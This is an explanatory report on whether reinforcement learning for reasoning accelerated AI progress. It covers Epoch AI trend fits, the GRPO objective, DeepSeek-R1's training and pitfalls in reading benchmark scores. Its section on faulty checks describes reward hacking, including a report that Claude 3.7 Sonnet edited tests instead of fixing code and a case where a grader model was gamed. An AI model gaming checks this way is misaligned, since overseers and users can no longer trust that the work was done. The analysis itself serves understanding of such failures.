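# How reinforcement learning for reasoning changes the pace of AI progress

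## The claim to be judged and the terms it needs

Reasoning training is a method for improving language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The model attempts a problem in many written steps, an automatic check marks the result, and the training makes successful attempts more likely. It is a form of reinforcement learning, an older branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, released the first prominent model trained this way, o1, in September 2024. Other leading developers followed within months, and scores on tests of mathematics, programming and science rose fast over the same period.

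AI capabilities were rising before o1, too. Mint's October 2026 history of AI and mathematics starts with a test of grade-school problems that OpenAI's researchers tried in 2021, on which children aged nine to twelve scored 60% and the model scored 55%. By 2023, a year before o1, OpenAI's top model could do the same test easily and scored 700 out of 800 on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college-entrance exam. By October 2026, Mint was crediting an unreleased OpenAI model with solutions to several hundred open research problems. Fast progress alone is therefore little evidence for the claim to be judged, which is that reinforcement learning for reasoning made AI capabilities rise faster than they had under pretraining alone. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text.

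Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps statistics on AI, has stated the claim in a testable form. Its *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well several curves fit four measures of capability and found strong evidence of faster progress on three. The best fit for those three was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and climbed roughly two to three times as steeply. Epoch AI warns that heavier reinforcement learning arrived within the same few months as other changes, notably longer thinking when answering, so the timing doesn't identify a single cause. It also warns that the measures that sped up rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check answers, so "AI capabilities" may be too broad a name for what accelerated.

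### How a language model learns and answers

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next token is. Tokens are words or pieces of words. The model writes an answer by choosing one token, adding it to the text and repeating. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, which are adjustable numbers, often many billions of them. During pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct tokens more likely. The pretrained model has a great deal of general knowledge but is not yet much use as an assistant.

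Well before o1, developers were further training pretrained models on human ratings of their answers to make them more helpful, a technique called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The phrase "pretraining alone" is therefore slightly inaccurate for earlier chatbots. They had this later stage too, but lacked heavy reinforcement learning on multi-step problems with checkable answers. The base model is the model just before that reinforcement learning begins. A fair test of reasoning training compares a model with its own base model, not with the developer's product from the year before.

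In reasoning training, the reward is usually verifiable, meaning that it comes from a check, such as whether an answer matches a known one, a program passes its tests, or proof-checking software accepts a proof. An Epoch AI newsletter essay from early 2025 described a very simple version, in which the Chinese company DeepSeek rewarded its R1 model for correct final answers and ignored the quality of the steps in between. The model still learned to write long and useful working.

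That working is the chain of thought, the text a model writes on its way to an answer. Chains of thought are older than reasoning training. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, described o1 as a specialised extension of a 2022 prompting trick, in which users told a model to "think step by step". The Epoch AI essay points out that the original GPT-4 gained little when users asked it to think for longer. Reasoning training made longer chains more useful. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI's announcement of o1, reported that the model's accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent thinking.

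Every token takes computation, so longer chains of thought take more of it. Engineers count computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication. By a common rule of thumb, a model uses about two FLOP per parameter for each token it writes. A model with 100 billion parameters would then need about 20 trillion FLOP for an answer of 100 tokens, and a hundred times that for a chain of thought of 10,000 tokens. The computation used to produce answers is called inference compute, while the computation a developer uses to train the model before release is called training compute. Inference compute grows with the length of the chain and the number of attempts, and anyone comparing two models needs to know how much each of them used.

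A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. One benchmark OpenAI used when it announced o1 was the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. On this exam, o1 averaged 74%, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model from earlier in 2024. Benchmarks become less useful as models improve. In the same announcement, OpenAI said that two older mathematics tests, including the grade-school test of 2021, no longer distinguished the best models from each other.

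### From o1 to the whole field

OpenAI released o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini on 12 September 2024, and the full o1 on 17 December. DeepSeek-R1 came out on 20 January 2025, according to release dates Epoch AI compiled for a September 2026 update of its trend analysis. DeepSeek published the model's parameters and an account of its training. The Epoch AI essay cites an estimate that the reinforcement learning cost only about $1 million, when leading developers often spent tens of millions on pretraining a single model. The method was bound to spread because it was cheap and publicly described. Some developers plainly didn't need DeepSeek's account, though, since Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking one day after R1.

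Anthropic followed with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025, OpenAI with o3 on 16 April, and the French company Mistral with Magistral Small on 10 June. The Chinese developers Alibaba and Moonshot released "Thinking" models in July and November. For its trend lines, Epoch AI counts every model released after OpenAI's GPT-4.5 (27 February 2025) as a reasoning model. This rule is simple but rough. In July 2025 Alibaba released "Instruct" and "Thinking" versions of the same Qwen3 model on the same day, and the rule counts both as reasoning models. But it does reflect a difficulty in judging causes, because since early 2025 there have been hardly any frontier models without reasoning training to serve as a comparison.

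In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent ranking of models, with a score of 65 (PYMNTS, *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*). Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra also topped Epoch AI's index. But in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested these two models and four others on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the institute's standard for an employee.

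### Three meanings of "pace"

People who say that AI is speeding up may have any of three quantities in mind.

One measure of pace is points gained per year on a fixed scale. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, or ECI, combines many benchmarks into a single score per model. According to its September 2026 update, the record score rises by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models. The size of a point is arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the distance between those two models. A step from 150 to 160 may not take as much ingenuity as a step from 130 to 140, or matter as much.

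Pace can also be measured by the doubling time of task length. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in the working time of a skilled human, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Progress is steady by this measure when the doubling time stays constant. A horizon that goes from 30 minutes to one hour, then two hours, then four, at equal intervals is not accelerating, although the gain in minutes is larger every time and a graph with a linear scale bends upwards.

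The last is the fall in cost of a fixed capability. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its cheaper model GPT-6.2 Sol outscored the earlier flagship GPT-6 Astra on an OpenAI test of everyday tasks, at about a seventh of the cost. Both the test and the figures come from OpenAI, which sells the models. Cost per task and price per token need separate treatment because they can fall by different amounts. The article reports that OpenAI cut the token price of its flagship by 20%, but on one test of professional work the new flagship beat the old one at less than a third of the cost.

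The three can disagree. Take an invented developer whose best model, each January, looks like this:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Verdict on the second interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on a fixed index | 130 | 140 | 150 | Same pace: 10 points a year both times |
| Time horizon | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 4 hours | Faster: doubling time falls from 12 months to 6 |
| Cost of a task that the Year 1 model could already do | $8 | $1 | $0.50 | Slower: an eightfold fall, then a twofold one |

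All three verdicts are correct. The developer might have focused on long programming tasks and left its cheap models alone, which would lengthen the time horizon but only slightly raise an index of many benchmarks. Which measure matters depends on the risk being considered. The time horizon is more relevant to the risk of a long autonomous intrusion into a computer network, while cost matters more if the concern is that thousands of petty criminals will be able to afford a capable model.

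Measures within a single index can also rank models differently. GPT-6 Astra set the overall ECI record with a score of 166. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee split the index by subject and found that Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167.

### A jump in level or a change in rate

Suppose a capability index has been gaining 10 points a year, and a new training method arrives after the second reading. If the method gives a one-time jump, the yearly readings might be 100, 110, 130 and 140, with the gain returning to 10 points in the last year. If it permanently raises the rate to 20 points a year, they might be 100, 110, 130 and 150.

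The two series share their first three numbers, so an observer in the third year can't tell which one is under way. In the fourth year, the only evidence is a gap of 10 points. Real changes can be smaller than that, and real scores are uncertain. For example, Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5, which set a record in June 2026, runs from about 159 to 166.

The difference between a one-time jump and a changed rate grows over time. If a dangerous ability appears at an index score of 200, it arrives in year 11 on the old trend and in year 10 after the jump. Every other threshold beyond the jump also comes exactly one year early. With the changed rate, the ability arrives halfway through year 6, four and a half years early, and higher thresholds are reached even further ahead of the old trend. A defender can absorb a jump by doing next year's work now, but under a changed rate they have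 to work permanently faster or accept less and less warning. Epoch AI's April 2026 report found signs of both effects together, so it is worth asking how much of the gain comes from each.

### Four questions, in order

Someone who has to act on the claim needs to know whether the gain is real, whether the training caused it, whether it will continue, and whether it invalidates a security assumption. The order matters because a "no" to an early question can make the later ones irrelevant, or at least change them.

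A gain is real if it would show up on new problems of the same kind. Scores can also rise because test questions leaked into the training data, the newer model had more attempts or more time to think, or the scoring was faulty. Hong's result is a reminder that a record on an index is different from competent office work, though it doesn't show that the index gains aren't real.

It is harder to show that reasoning training caused the acceleration. In an earlier analysis Epoch AI dated the acceleration of its index to April 2024, five months before anyone outside OpenAI could use o1. That date is puzzling if reasoning training was the cause, but it doesn't refute the explanation, because estimates of such break dates are imprecise. The case for a rival explanation, that AI is speeding up AI research, has since grown stronger. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own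 development?* quotes METR's estimate that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and METR attributes most of that speed-up to AI doing part of the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the attribution. The two explanations also overlap, because the models that help with the research are presumably products of reasoning training themselves.

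Whether the gain continues depends partly on money. A method that cost $1 million in early 2025 left much room for bigger budgets, and the Epoch AI essay predicted much better results as developers raised their spending by a few orders of magnitude. Spending can't keep growing that fast once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of a developer's budget. If the faster rate of progress lasted only two or three years, it would look like a large jump in hindsight.

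A security assumption is a belief about what attackers cannot do, or cannot do soon, on which some protective measure depends. Software companies, for example, assume that flaws in their products are hard enough to find that a fix usually reaches users before an attack does. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI's restricted security model, GPT-6 Cyber, found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing. That finding bears directly on the assumption, while a gain in index points does not. A model could gain 20 points in school mathematics without breaking any security assumption, but a two-point gain could break one if it came from finding flaws with little effort.

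## How reinforcement learning trains a model to reason

A reasoning-training run repeats the same cycle thousands of times. The training program draws a problem from a collection and has the model write several answers, which differ because the model picks each token partly at random. A checker gives each answer a reward, typically 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The program compares each answer's reward with the group's average, then adjusts the model's parameters so that the tokens of above-average answers become more likely and those of below-average answers less likely. The next cycle starts with the updated model.

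Real runs handle many problems at once. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) drew 512 problems per step and sampled 16 answers to each, so their model wrote 8,192 answers before any update. The model learns from its own attempts, whereas in supervised fine-tuning it learns to reproduce example answers written by people or other models. According to *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026), the standard order is pretraining, then supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning.

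Suppose the model writes eight answers to a problem, and the two correct ones get a reward of 1 while the rest get 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 0.433. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation. A correct answer gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58, so the eight advantages sum to zero. A correct answer gets a larger advantage when correct answers are rarer, and a single one among sixteen would get +3.87.

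Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage. If a correct answer contains a blunder and a lucky recovery, the update reinforces both. The method works because, over many answers, useful steps appear more often in correct answers than in wrong ones.

### The GRPO objective

This way of scoring answers against their group comes from group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and later used for R1. Training adjusts the model to make the following quantity as large as possible:

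$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{S_1+S_2+\dots+S_G}{G}\right],\qquad S_i=\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{t=1}^{n_i}\Big(\min(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ c_{i,t}A_i)-\beta D_{i,t}\Big)$$

where

$$\rho_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{old}(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})},\qquad A_i=\frac{r_i-m}{s}$$

- $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over problems $q$ and the answers sampled for them.
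- $G$ is the number of answers in the group, and $S_i$ is the contribution of the $i$-th answer, averaged over its $n_i$ tokens.
- $o_{i,t}$ is the $t$-th token of that answer, and $o_{i,<t}$ is everything before that token.
- $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the current model assigns to a token. $\pi_{old}$ is the probability under the model as it stood when it wrote the answers.
- $\rho_{i,t}$ is the ratio of those two probabilities, so 1.1 means that the token has become 10% more likely.
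- $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $A_i$ is the answer's advantage.
- $c_{i,t}$ is the clipped ratio, which equals $\rho_{i,t}$ but cannot go below $1-\varepsilon$ or above $1+\varepsilon$. The constant $\varepsilon$ thus sets how far the ratio can move before clipping applies.
- $D_{i,t}$ measures how far the current model has moved from a reference model, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that counts.

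The ratio is needed because writing answers takes a lot of compute, so developers update the model several times on each batch. R1-Zero, the experimental model that preceded R1, wrote 8,192 answers at a time, and DeepSeek trained it on them in 16 portions. By the last portion, the model had changed 15 times since writing the answers.

Clipping limits how far one batch can push the model. Suppose $\varepsilon$ = 0.2 and a token had a probability of 0.50 when the model wrote a correct answer. Raising that probability increases the objective only up to 0.60. Beyond that, the clipped term stays constant, and because the formula takes the smaller of the two terms, a further rise brings no gain. In a wrong answer, making the same token less likely stops increasing the objective at 0.40. If a token in a wrong answer has instead become more likely, the unclipped term is smaller, so the update still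 pushes the token's probability down. In R1's first reinforcement-learning stage, DeepSeek set a very loose limit of $\varepsilon$ = 10, so clipping began only once a ratio passed 11. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on the model, explains that low values of $\varepsilon$ discard the learning signal from too many tokens, while high values can make training unstable.

The penalty $D$ equals $x - \ln x - 1$, where $x$ is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the current model's. It is zero when the two probabilities are equal and about 0.19 when the current model has doubled the reference model's probability. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek multiplied the penalty by a $\beta$ of 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps, so the penalty weakly discouraged changes from a recent version of the model rather than from the starting model. Other developers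 have dropped the penalty. *AgentMath* (2025), which describes a model that solves mathematics problems with tools, omits it to encourage exploration.

GRPO's predecessor, proximal policy optimization (PPO), compares each answer's reward with a prediction from a second model, usually about as large as the one in training. The second model must make that prediction from a half-finished answer, which is especially hard when a long chain of thought may later reverse its early steps. GRPO compares each answer with the group's mean reward instead. This requires more answers per problem because, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, an answer's advantage depends entirely on the other answers in its group. In DeepSeek's own comparison on a mathematics benchmark, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at its usual setting but nearly as well after careful tuning, so GRPO's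 main advantage is being cheaper and easier to run. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, Patel and AJ (2025) expected the leading laboratories to keep using private variants of PPO. GRPO is the best-documented version of the method, but it may not be what OpenAI or Anthropic runs.

### Why problem difficulty matters

If all eight answers are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (Programmers add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.) The model then learns nothing from the problem, even though generating the answers took as much computation as usual.

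A group of answers is useful if it contains both successes and failures. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, a group of $G$ answers is useful with probability $1-p^G-(1-p)^G$. With 16 answers, a problem that the model solves half the time is almost certain to give a signal, while one that it solves 1% of the time gives a signal in only 15% of groups. With 64 answers, the number DeepSeek used in 2024, that figure rises to 47%, but generating them takes four times as much compute.

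Developers therefore want problems that the current model solves only some of the time. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from such training, recommends dropping tasks with success rates near 0% or 100% before a run starts. The recipe recommended in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) filters out groups of attempts that all receive the same reward. Problems also stop being useful during a run once the model has mastered them. Alibaba used fewer than 4,000 questions for one stage of training its Qwen model, but Patel and AJ point out that finding questions both hard enough and within the model's range took a lot of filtering and computation. They also report that laboratories were recruiting people with science PhDs to write suitable questions.

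### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek made R1-Zero to test how well a model could learn through reinforcement learning without human demonstrations of reasoning. The researchers trained DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, directly with the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO, skipping supervised fine-tuning. They used a short template to instruct the model to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. Half the reward was for a correct answer, checked automatically, and half was for following this format, with no separate reward for longer reasoning.

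The run took 10,400 steps. At each step, the model generated 16 answers to each of 32 problems, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the contest OpenAI had used to present o1, the model's single-attempt accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking a majority vote over several answers raised the final figure to 86.7%. On MATH, a collection of competition problems sorted into five levels of difficulty, accuracy on the three easiest levels quickly reached 90% to 95% and stayed there, while accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 55% to about 90%.

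The answers also grew steadily longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was nearly absent early on and spiked after step 8,000, which DeepSeek presents as an "aha moment" in the model's development. But at step 8,200 the researchers raised the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. Accuracy and answer length both jumped at that point, so at least some of the late improvement came from the researchers' change.

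R1-Zero was trained from V3-Base, whose pretraining data contained a great deal of mathematics and code, as well as web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek argues that this data let the base model produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to pick out. The training turned a model that seldom solved these problems into one that usually did, but the experiment does not show whether it added new abilities or made existing ones reliable.

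The R1-Zero training run used a modest amount of computation. DeepSeek ran 512 Nvidia H800 AI chips (GPUs) for about 198 hours, or roughly 100,000 GPU hours. Khatri and colleagues put that at 3.75% of the model's pretraining compute. At a rental price of $2 per GPU hour, DeepSeek values the R1-Zero run at $202,000 and the whole sequence up to the finished R1 at $294,000, well below the outside estimate of $1 million from early 2025. Both of DeepSeek's figures leave out failed runs and preliminary experiments. These could add a lot, since Epoch AI found that final training runs made up a small share of research computing at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax.

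### Mid-training and distillation

R1-Zero was a poor product because its reasoning was hard to read and mixed English and Chinese, and it did badly at general writing. Developers therefore add other training stages before and after reinforcement learning.

Mid-training comes between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The model still predicts the next token, but on selected data rich in mathematics, code and worked reasoning. This helps because a model that never succeeds gets no signal from GRPO, while one that has seen relevant solutions succeeds at least occasionally. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) proves a version of this for a simple linear model. When the share $p$ of training examples with worked solutions is below one third, the task is hard to learn by next-token prediction alone. Adding reinforcement learning is then enough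 to reach perfect accuracy, in a number of rounds proportional to $\log((1-p)/p)$. By this formula, cutting the worked share from 1% to 0.1% adds only about as many rounds as cutting it from 10% to 1%, but the formula gives no finite number when the share is zero. In the same proof, answers lengthen at a predictable rate during training. It is unknown how closely a large commercial model follows the theorem.

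For R1, DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand worked solutions, many of them cleaned-up answers from R1-Zero, and then applied reinforcement learning. The resulting model wrote answers to a large set of problems, and DeepSeek kept about 600,000 correct ones. It added 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks, fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model on the combined set, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek tested the model after every stage:

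| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general requests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 24.7 |
| Base model fine-tuned on a few thousand solutions | 59.0 | 50.1 |
| The same after reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 55.8 |
| Fresh base model fine-tuned on 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| The same after more reinforcement learning (R1) | 79.8 | 87.6 |

This extra work raised the mathematics score by less than two points over R1-Zero, but it made the model a usable assistant. The fourth row is more important for judging causes. That copy of the base model scored 78.1% before any reinforcement learning of its own, after training only to imitate filtered answers from a model that had already undergone reinforcement learning.

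This kind of imitation is called distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. DeepSeek used the same 800,000 examples to distil R1's reasoning into six smaller models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. A developer can also distil an old model into its successor. A distilled model's reasoning scores can therefore result from reinforcement learning done on a different model, perhaps at a different company.

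Distillation and GRPO may change a model's internals in different ways. *Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) compared which attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) were active before and after each kind of training. Distillation added many lasting heads, while GRPO switched a few on and off as the reward fluctuated. The evidence that the new heads do the reasoning is weak. Disabling them in a small distilled model cut its AIME score from 30.0% to 26.6%, or one problem out of 30, and disabling them in a larger model raised the score.

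### Tools, agents and training environments

Without tools, a model solving a mathematics problem writes one uninterrupted text. To teach it to use tools, the training program lets the model pause and issue a command, such as a web search or a few lines of Python. The program runs the command, inserts the result into the text and lets the model continue. The reward can still come from a check of the final answer, and GRPO needs little change. *AgentMath* and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) both use GRPO this way. R1 couldn't use tools, but three months later OpenAI's o3 could zoom in on a photograph, reason about the details, run a calculation and reason further. A model that works through a long series of such actions is called an agent.

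A training environment for an agent combines a task, the tools for doing it and an automatic check of the result. DeepSeek's data for R1 included 8,000 simple cases built from real software bugs. Each had a description of the fault, the faulty code and a set of tests, and the model had to change the code so that every test passed. *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) describes more elaborate environments, such as imitation banking websites whose builders have to plan for almost every step an agent might take.

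According to Patel and AJ, an environment also has to respond quickly, since expensive chips may sit idle while an agent waits. It has to run many attempts in parallel, recover from crashes, and stop the agent from using up the machine's resources or escaping. Long tasks are harder still, because an attempt that lasts hours delays the update that depends on it. DeepSeek said it did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because checking was slow, and the scores fit that explanation. R1 scored 49.2% on a benchmark of real software repairs, compared with 42.0% for DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary chat model built on the same base. On the AIME, R1 scored 79.8%, compared with 39.2% for V3.

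### The growing share of training

Reinforcement-learning compute rose more than tenfold between o1 and o3, and by a similar factor between xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, according to developers' presentations cited by Khatri and colleagues. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining, so a tenfold increase would bring that share to more than a third. But Patel and AJ wrote in June 2025 that developers generally still spent little on reinforcement learning compared with pretraining.

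Meanwhile, pretraining had stopped growing at its old rate. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* says that OpenAI increased pretraining by a factor of a million between GPT-1 and GPT-4. OpenAI increased it by another factor of ten for GPT-4.5, but soon withdrew that model. SemiAnalysis, the research firm that published Patel and AJ's article, later claimed that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used GPT-4o's base model, and that 18 months of gains therefore came entirely from later stages of training. If true, this would be some of the best evidence that reasoning training is powerful, but SemiAnalysis is an outside firm describing OpenAI's internal affairs.

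Figures for 2026 are less direct. An executive at Scale AI, which supplies training data and environments to AI developers, told Kantrowitz in February that more than half of its training work involved reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months before. One supplier's workload could change much faster than the use of computing power, though. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that Cursor, which makes programming tools, disclosed using more compute for reinforcement learning on its Composer 1.5 model than for pretraining the base model. The article claims that the same is now true of frontier laboratories in general. One specialised coding model isn't enough evidence for that, and DeepSeek-R1, another of the article's examples, is a poor fit given R1-Zero's 3.75%.

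Even an exact figure for reinforcement learning's share of compute would not show how that compute is used. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) points out that it is divided between writing answers, scoring them and updating the model. Two developers could use the same total even if one put more of it into extra attempts per problem and the other into a large model that grades the attempts.

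### When the check is faulty

Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing what the task's designer intended. In a harmless robotics example from Patel and AJ, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one, and they rewarded it based on the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the block upside down, which raised the bottom face without any stacking.

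The training cycle amplifies such accidents. Suppose that one attempt in eight finds a loophole by chance and gets a reward of 1, while the seven honest attempts fail and get 0. The loophole attempt's advantage is +2.65, the same as a real solution would have received, so the update makes the loophole more likely to be used again. In the next round two attempts might use it, and later most of them, even if the model has no intention to cheat.

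For this reason DeepSeek used fixed rules to reward reasoning and left out mathematical proofs, which it found hard to check automatically. Rules can have loopholes too. Patel and AJ report that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes edited a program's tests instead of fixing the program. Tasks such as writing have no simple rule, so developers usually have a second model grade the answers. DeepSeek used such a grader for helpfulness in R1's final stage, but only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. In a run that DeepSeek published as a warning, the grader's scores kept rising while the model got worse at competitive programming.

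## Reading a gain on an exam or competition benchmark

Before counting a higher benchmark score as a capability gain, a reader should check who ran the test, whether the problems were new to the model, how many attempts and tokens it could use, what tools and software it ran with, whether the answer key is correct, and how large the sampling error is.

OpenAI's announcement of o1 shows how much the number of attempts can affect a score. On the 2024 AIME, the model scored 74% with a single attempt per problem, 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when a scoring program chose among 1,000. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled attempts is correct, so pass@1 is ordinary single-attempt accuracy. If a model has a 30% chance of solving each problem on any one attempt, its pass@1 is 30% and its pass@8 is 94%. Comparing one model's pass@8 with another's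 pass@1 could therefore show a threefold gain even if the two models were identical.

The AIME's questions and solutions appear online soon after each year's contest, so a later model's training data may include them. Researchers call this contamination. Testers can avoid it by using a contest held after the model's training ended or questions they have kept private.

Press accounts often omit the details needed for these checks. Mint reports that OpenAI's top model scored 23% on the hardest problems of a high-school competition test in mid-2023, and that its successor reached 95% "on that exam" by the end of 2024. The article doesn't name the test or give the number of attempts, and the second figure may include easier problems. The improvement was surely large, but readers can't work out its size from those two numbers.

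### Sampling error on a short exam

A year's AIME consists of two papers of 15 problems each. If those 30 problems are a random sample of the many that the examiners might have set, a score $p$ on $n$ problems has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times 0.2}{30}}\approx 0.073$$

for a model that scores 80%. That is about 7 percentage points, and the usual 95% interval of two standard errors either way runs from roughly 65% to 95%. With 500 problems the standard error would be 1.8 points. Averaging many attempts at each problem removes the luck of a single answer, but it can't remove the luck of which 30 problems the examiners chose.

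Suppose a new model solves 27 of the 30 AIME problems and its predecessor solved 24. If both attempted the same problems, the fair comparison is on those that only one of them solved. At best, the new model solved everything the old one did plus three more. If two equally good models differed on three problems, one of them would solve all three a quarter of the time, so a gain of ten percentage points is weak evidence that the new model is better. By contrast, o1's lead over GPT-4o on the AIME was about six standard errors, too large for chance to explain.

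### Contests with fresh problems

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sets six problems over two days and awards up to seven points for each written proof. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported five complete solutions and 35 points out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal. The problems were new, so contamination wasn't a concern. The Olympiad's coordinators marked Google DeepMind's answers, while OpenAI had three former medallists mark its proofs and then published the proofs for anyone to check.

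Members of the Lean community (2025) noted in an online discussion that OpenAI's model used no tools and had about as much time as the students, but that nobody outside the company knew how much computation it used. In a few hours, it could have run one chain of thought or thousands in parallel. A year earlier, specialised Google DeepMind systems had scored 28 points, but people first translated the problems into a formal language, and the systems took up to three days on some of them. The seven-point rise therefore understates the improvement, because the 2025 models worked from the problems in English and kept to the students' time limit.

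The formal language was Lean, which lets a computer check every step of a proof. Lean's own list of milestones includes a 2025 IMO gold for Harmonic's Aristotle and a silver for ByteDance's Seed Prover, both of which wrote their proofs in Lean.

At the world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) in September 2025, the best student team solved 11 of the 12 problems. OpenAI reported solving 12 and Google reported solving 10. OpenAI's score came from two models, a combination that customers could not buy. GPT-5 produced 11 of the accepted solutions, and an experimental model solved the last problem and chose which answers to submit.

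Tools made a bigger difference on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of about 2,500 questions written by specialists in many fields. In February 2025 OpenAI reported scores of 26.6% for its deep research system, which could search the web and run code, and 9.1% for o1, which could do neither. The answer key also has problems. FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated in 2025 that published evidence contradicted about 29% of the answers in a sample of the exam's chemistry and biology questions.

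### A harness, a set of tests and an answer key

A harness is the software around a model during a test. It passes the model each task, carries out its actions and controls what the model can still see of its earlier work. The ARC Prize Foundation, which sets puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI models, scored GPT-6 Astra twice on the day of its release in September 2026. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of small unfamiliar games, the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI. The model was the same in both runs, so the 37-point difference came from the software. Only the lower score is suitable for a trend line, because the foundation tests other developers' models with the standard harness too. The higher score is useful for judging what a customer with the right software could do.

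Faulty tests can distort scores in both directions. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software repairs, was long the main coding benchmark. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject some correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. A model that scores above 84% must therefore have passed some of these faulty problems, and a model that remembers the original programmer's repair has an advantage on them. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It recommended SWE-bench Pro as a successor and later audited that benchmark too.

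FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very hard math problems whose answers a computer can check. When its hardest section, Tier 4, came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In June 2026, Epoch AI issued a corrected version after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, which left Tier 4 with 43 problems. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4 in September, then solved the one problem that no AI had yet solved.

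The correction makes the two scores hard to compare exactly, but a rough upper bound for the 2025 model's corrected score is about 9%. That would be its score on the sound problems (5% divided by 0.58) if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems were faulty and it got no credit on any of them. Even on that generous assumption, nearly all of the rise to 97.6% remains.

| Test | Earlier score | Later score | Comparable? |
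|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 12% (GPT-4o) | 74% (o1, September 2024) | Yes: same problems, one attempt each, both run by OpenAI |
| IMO | 28/42 (Google DeepMind, July 2024) | 35/42 (Google DeepMind and OpenAI, July 2025) | Partly: new problems, and the 2024 systems had more time and human help |
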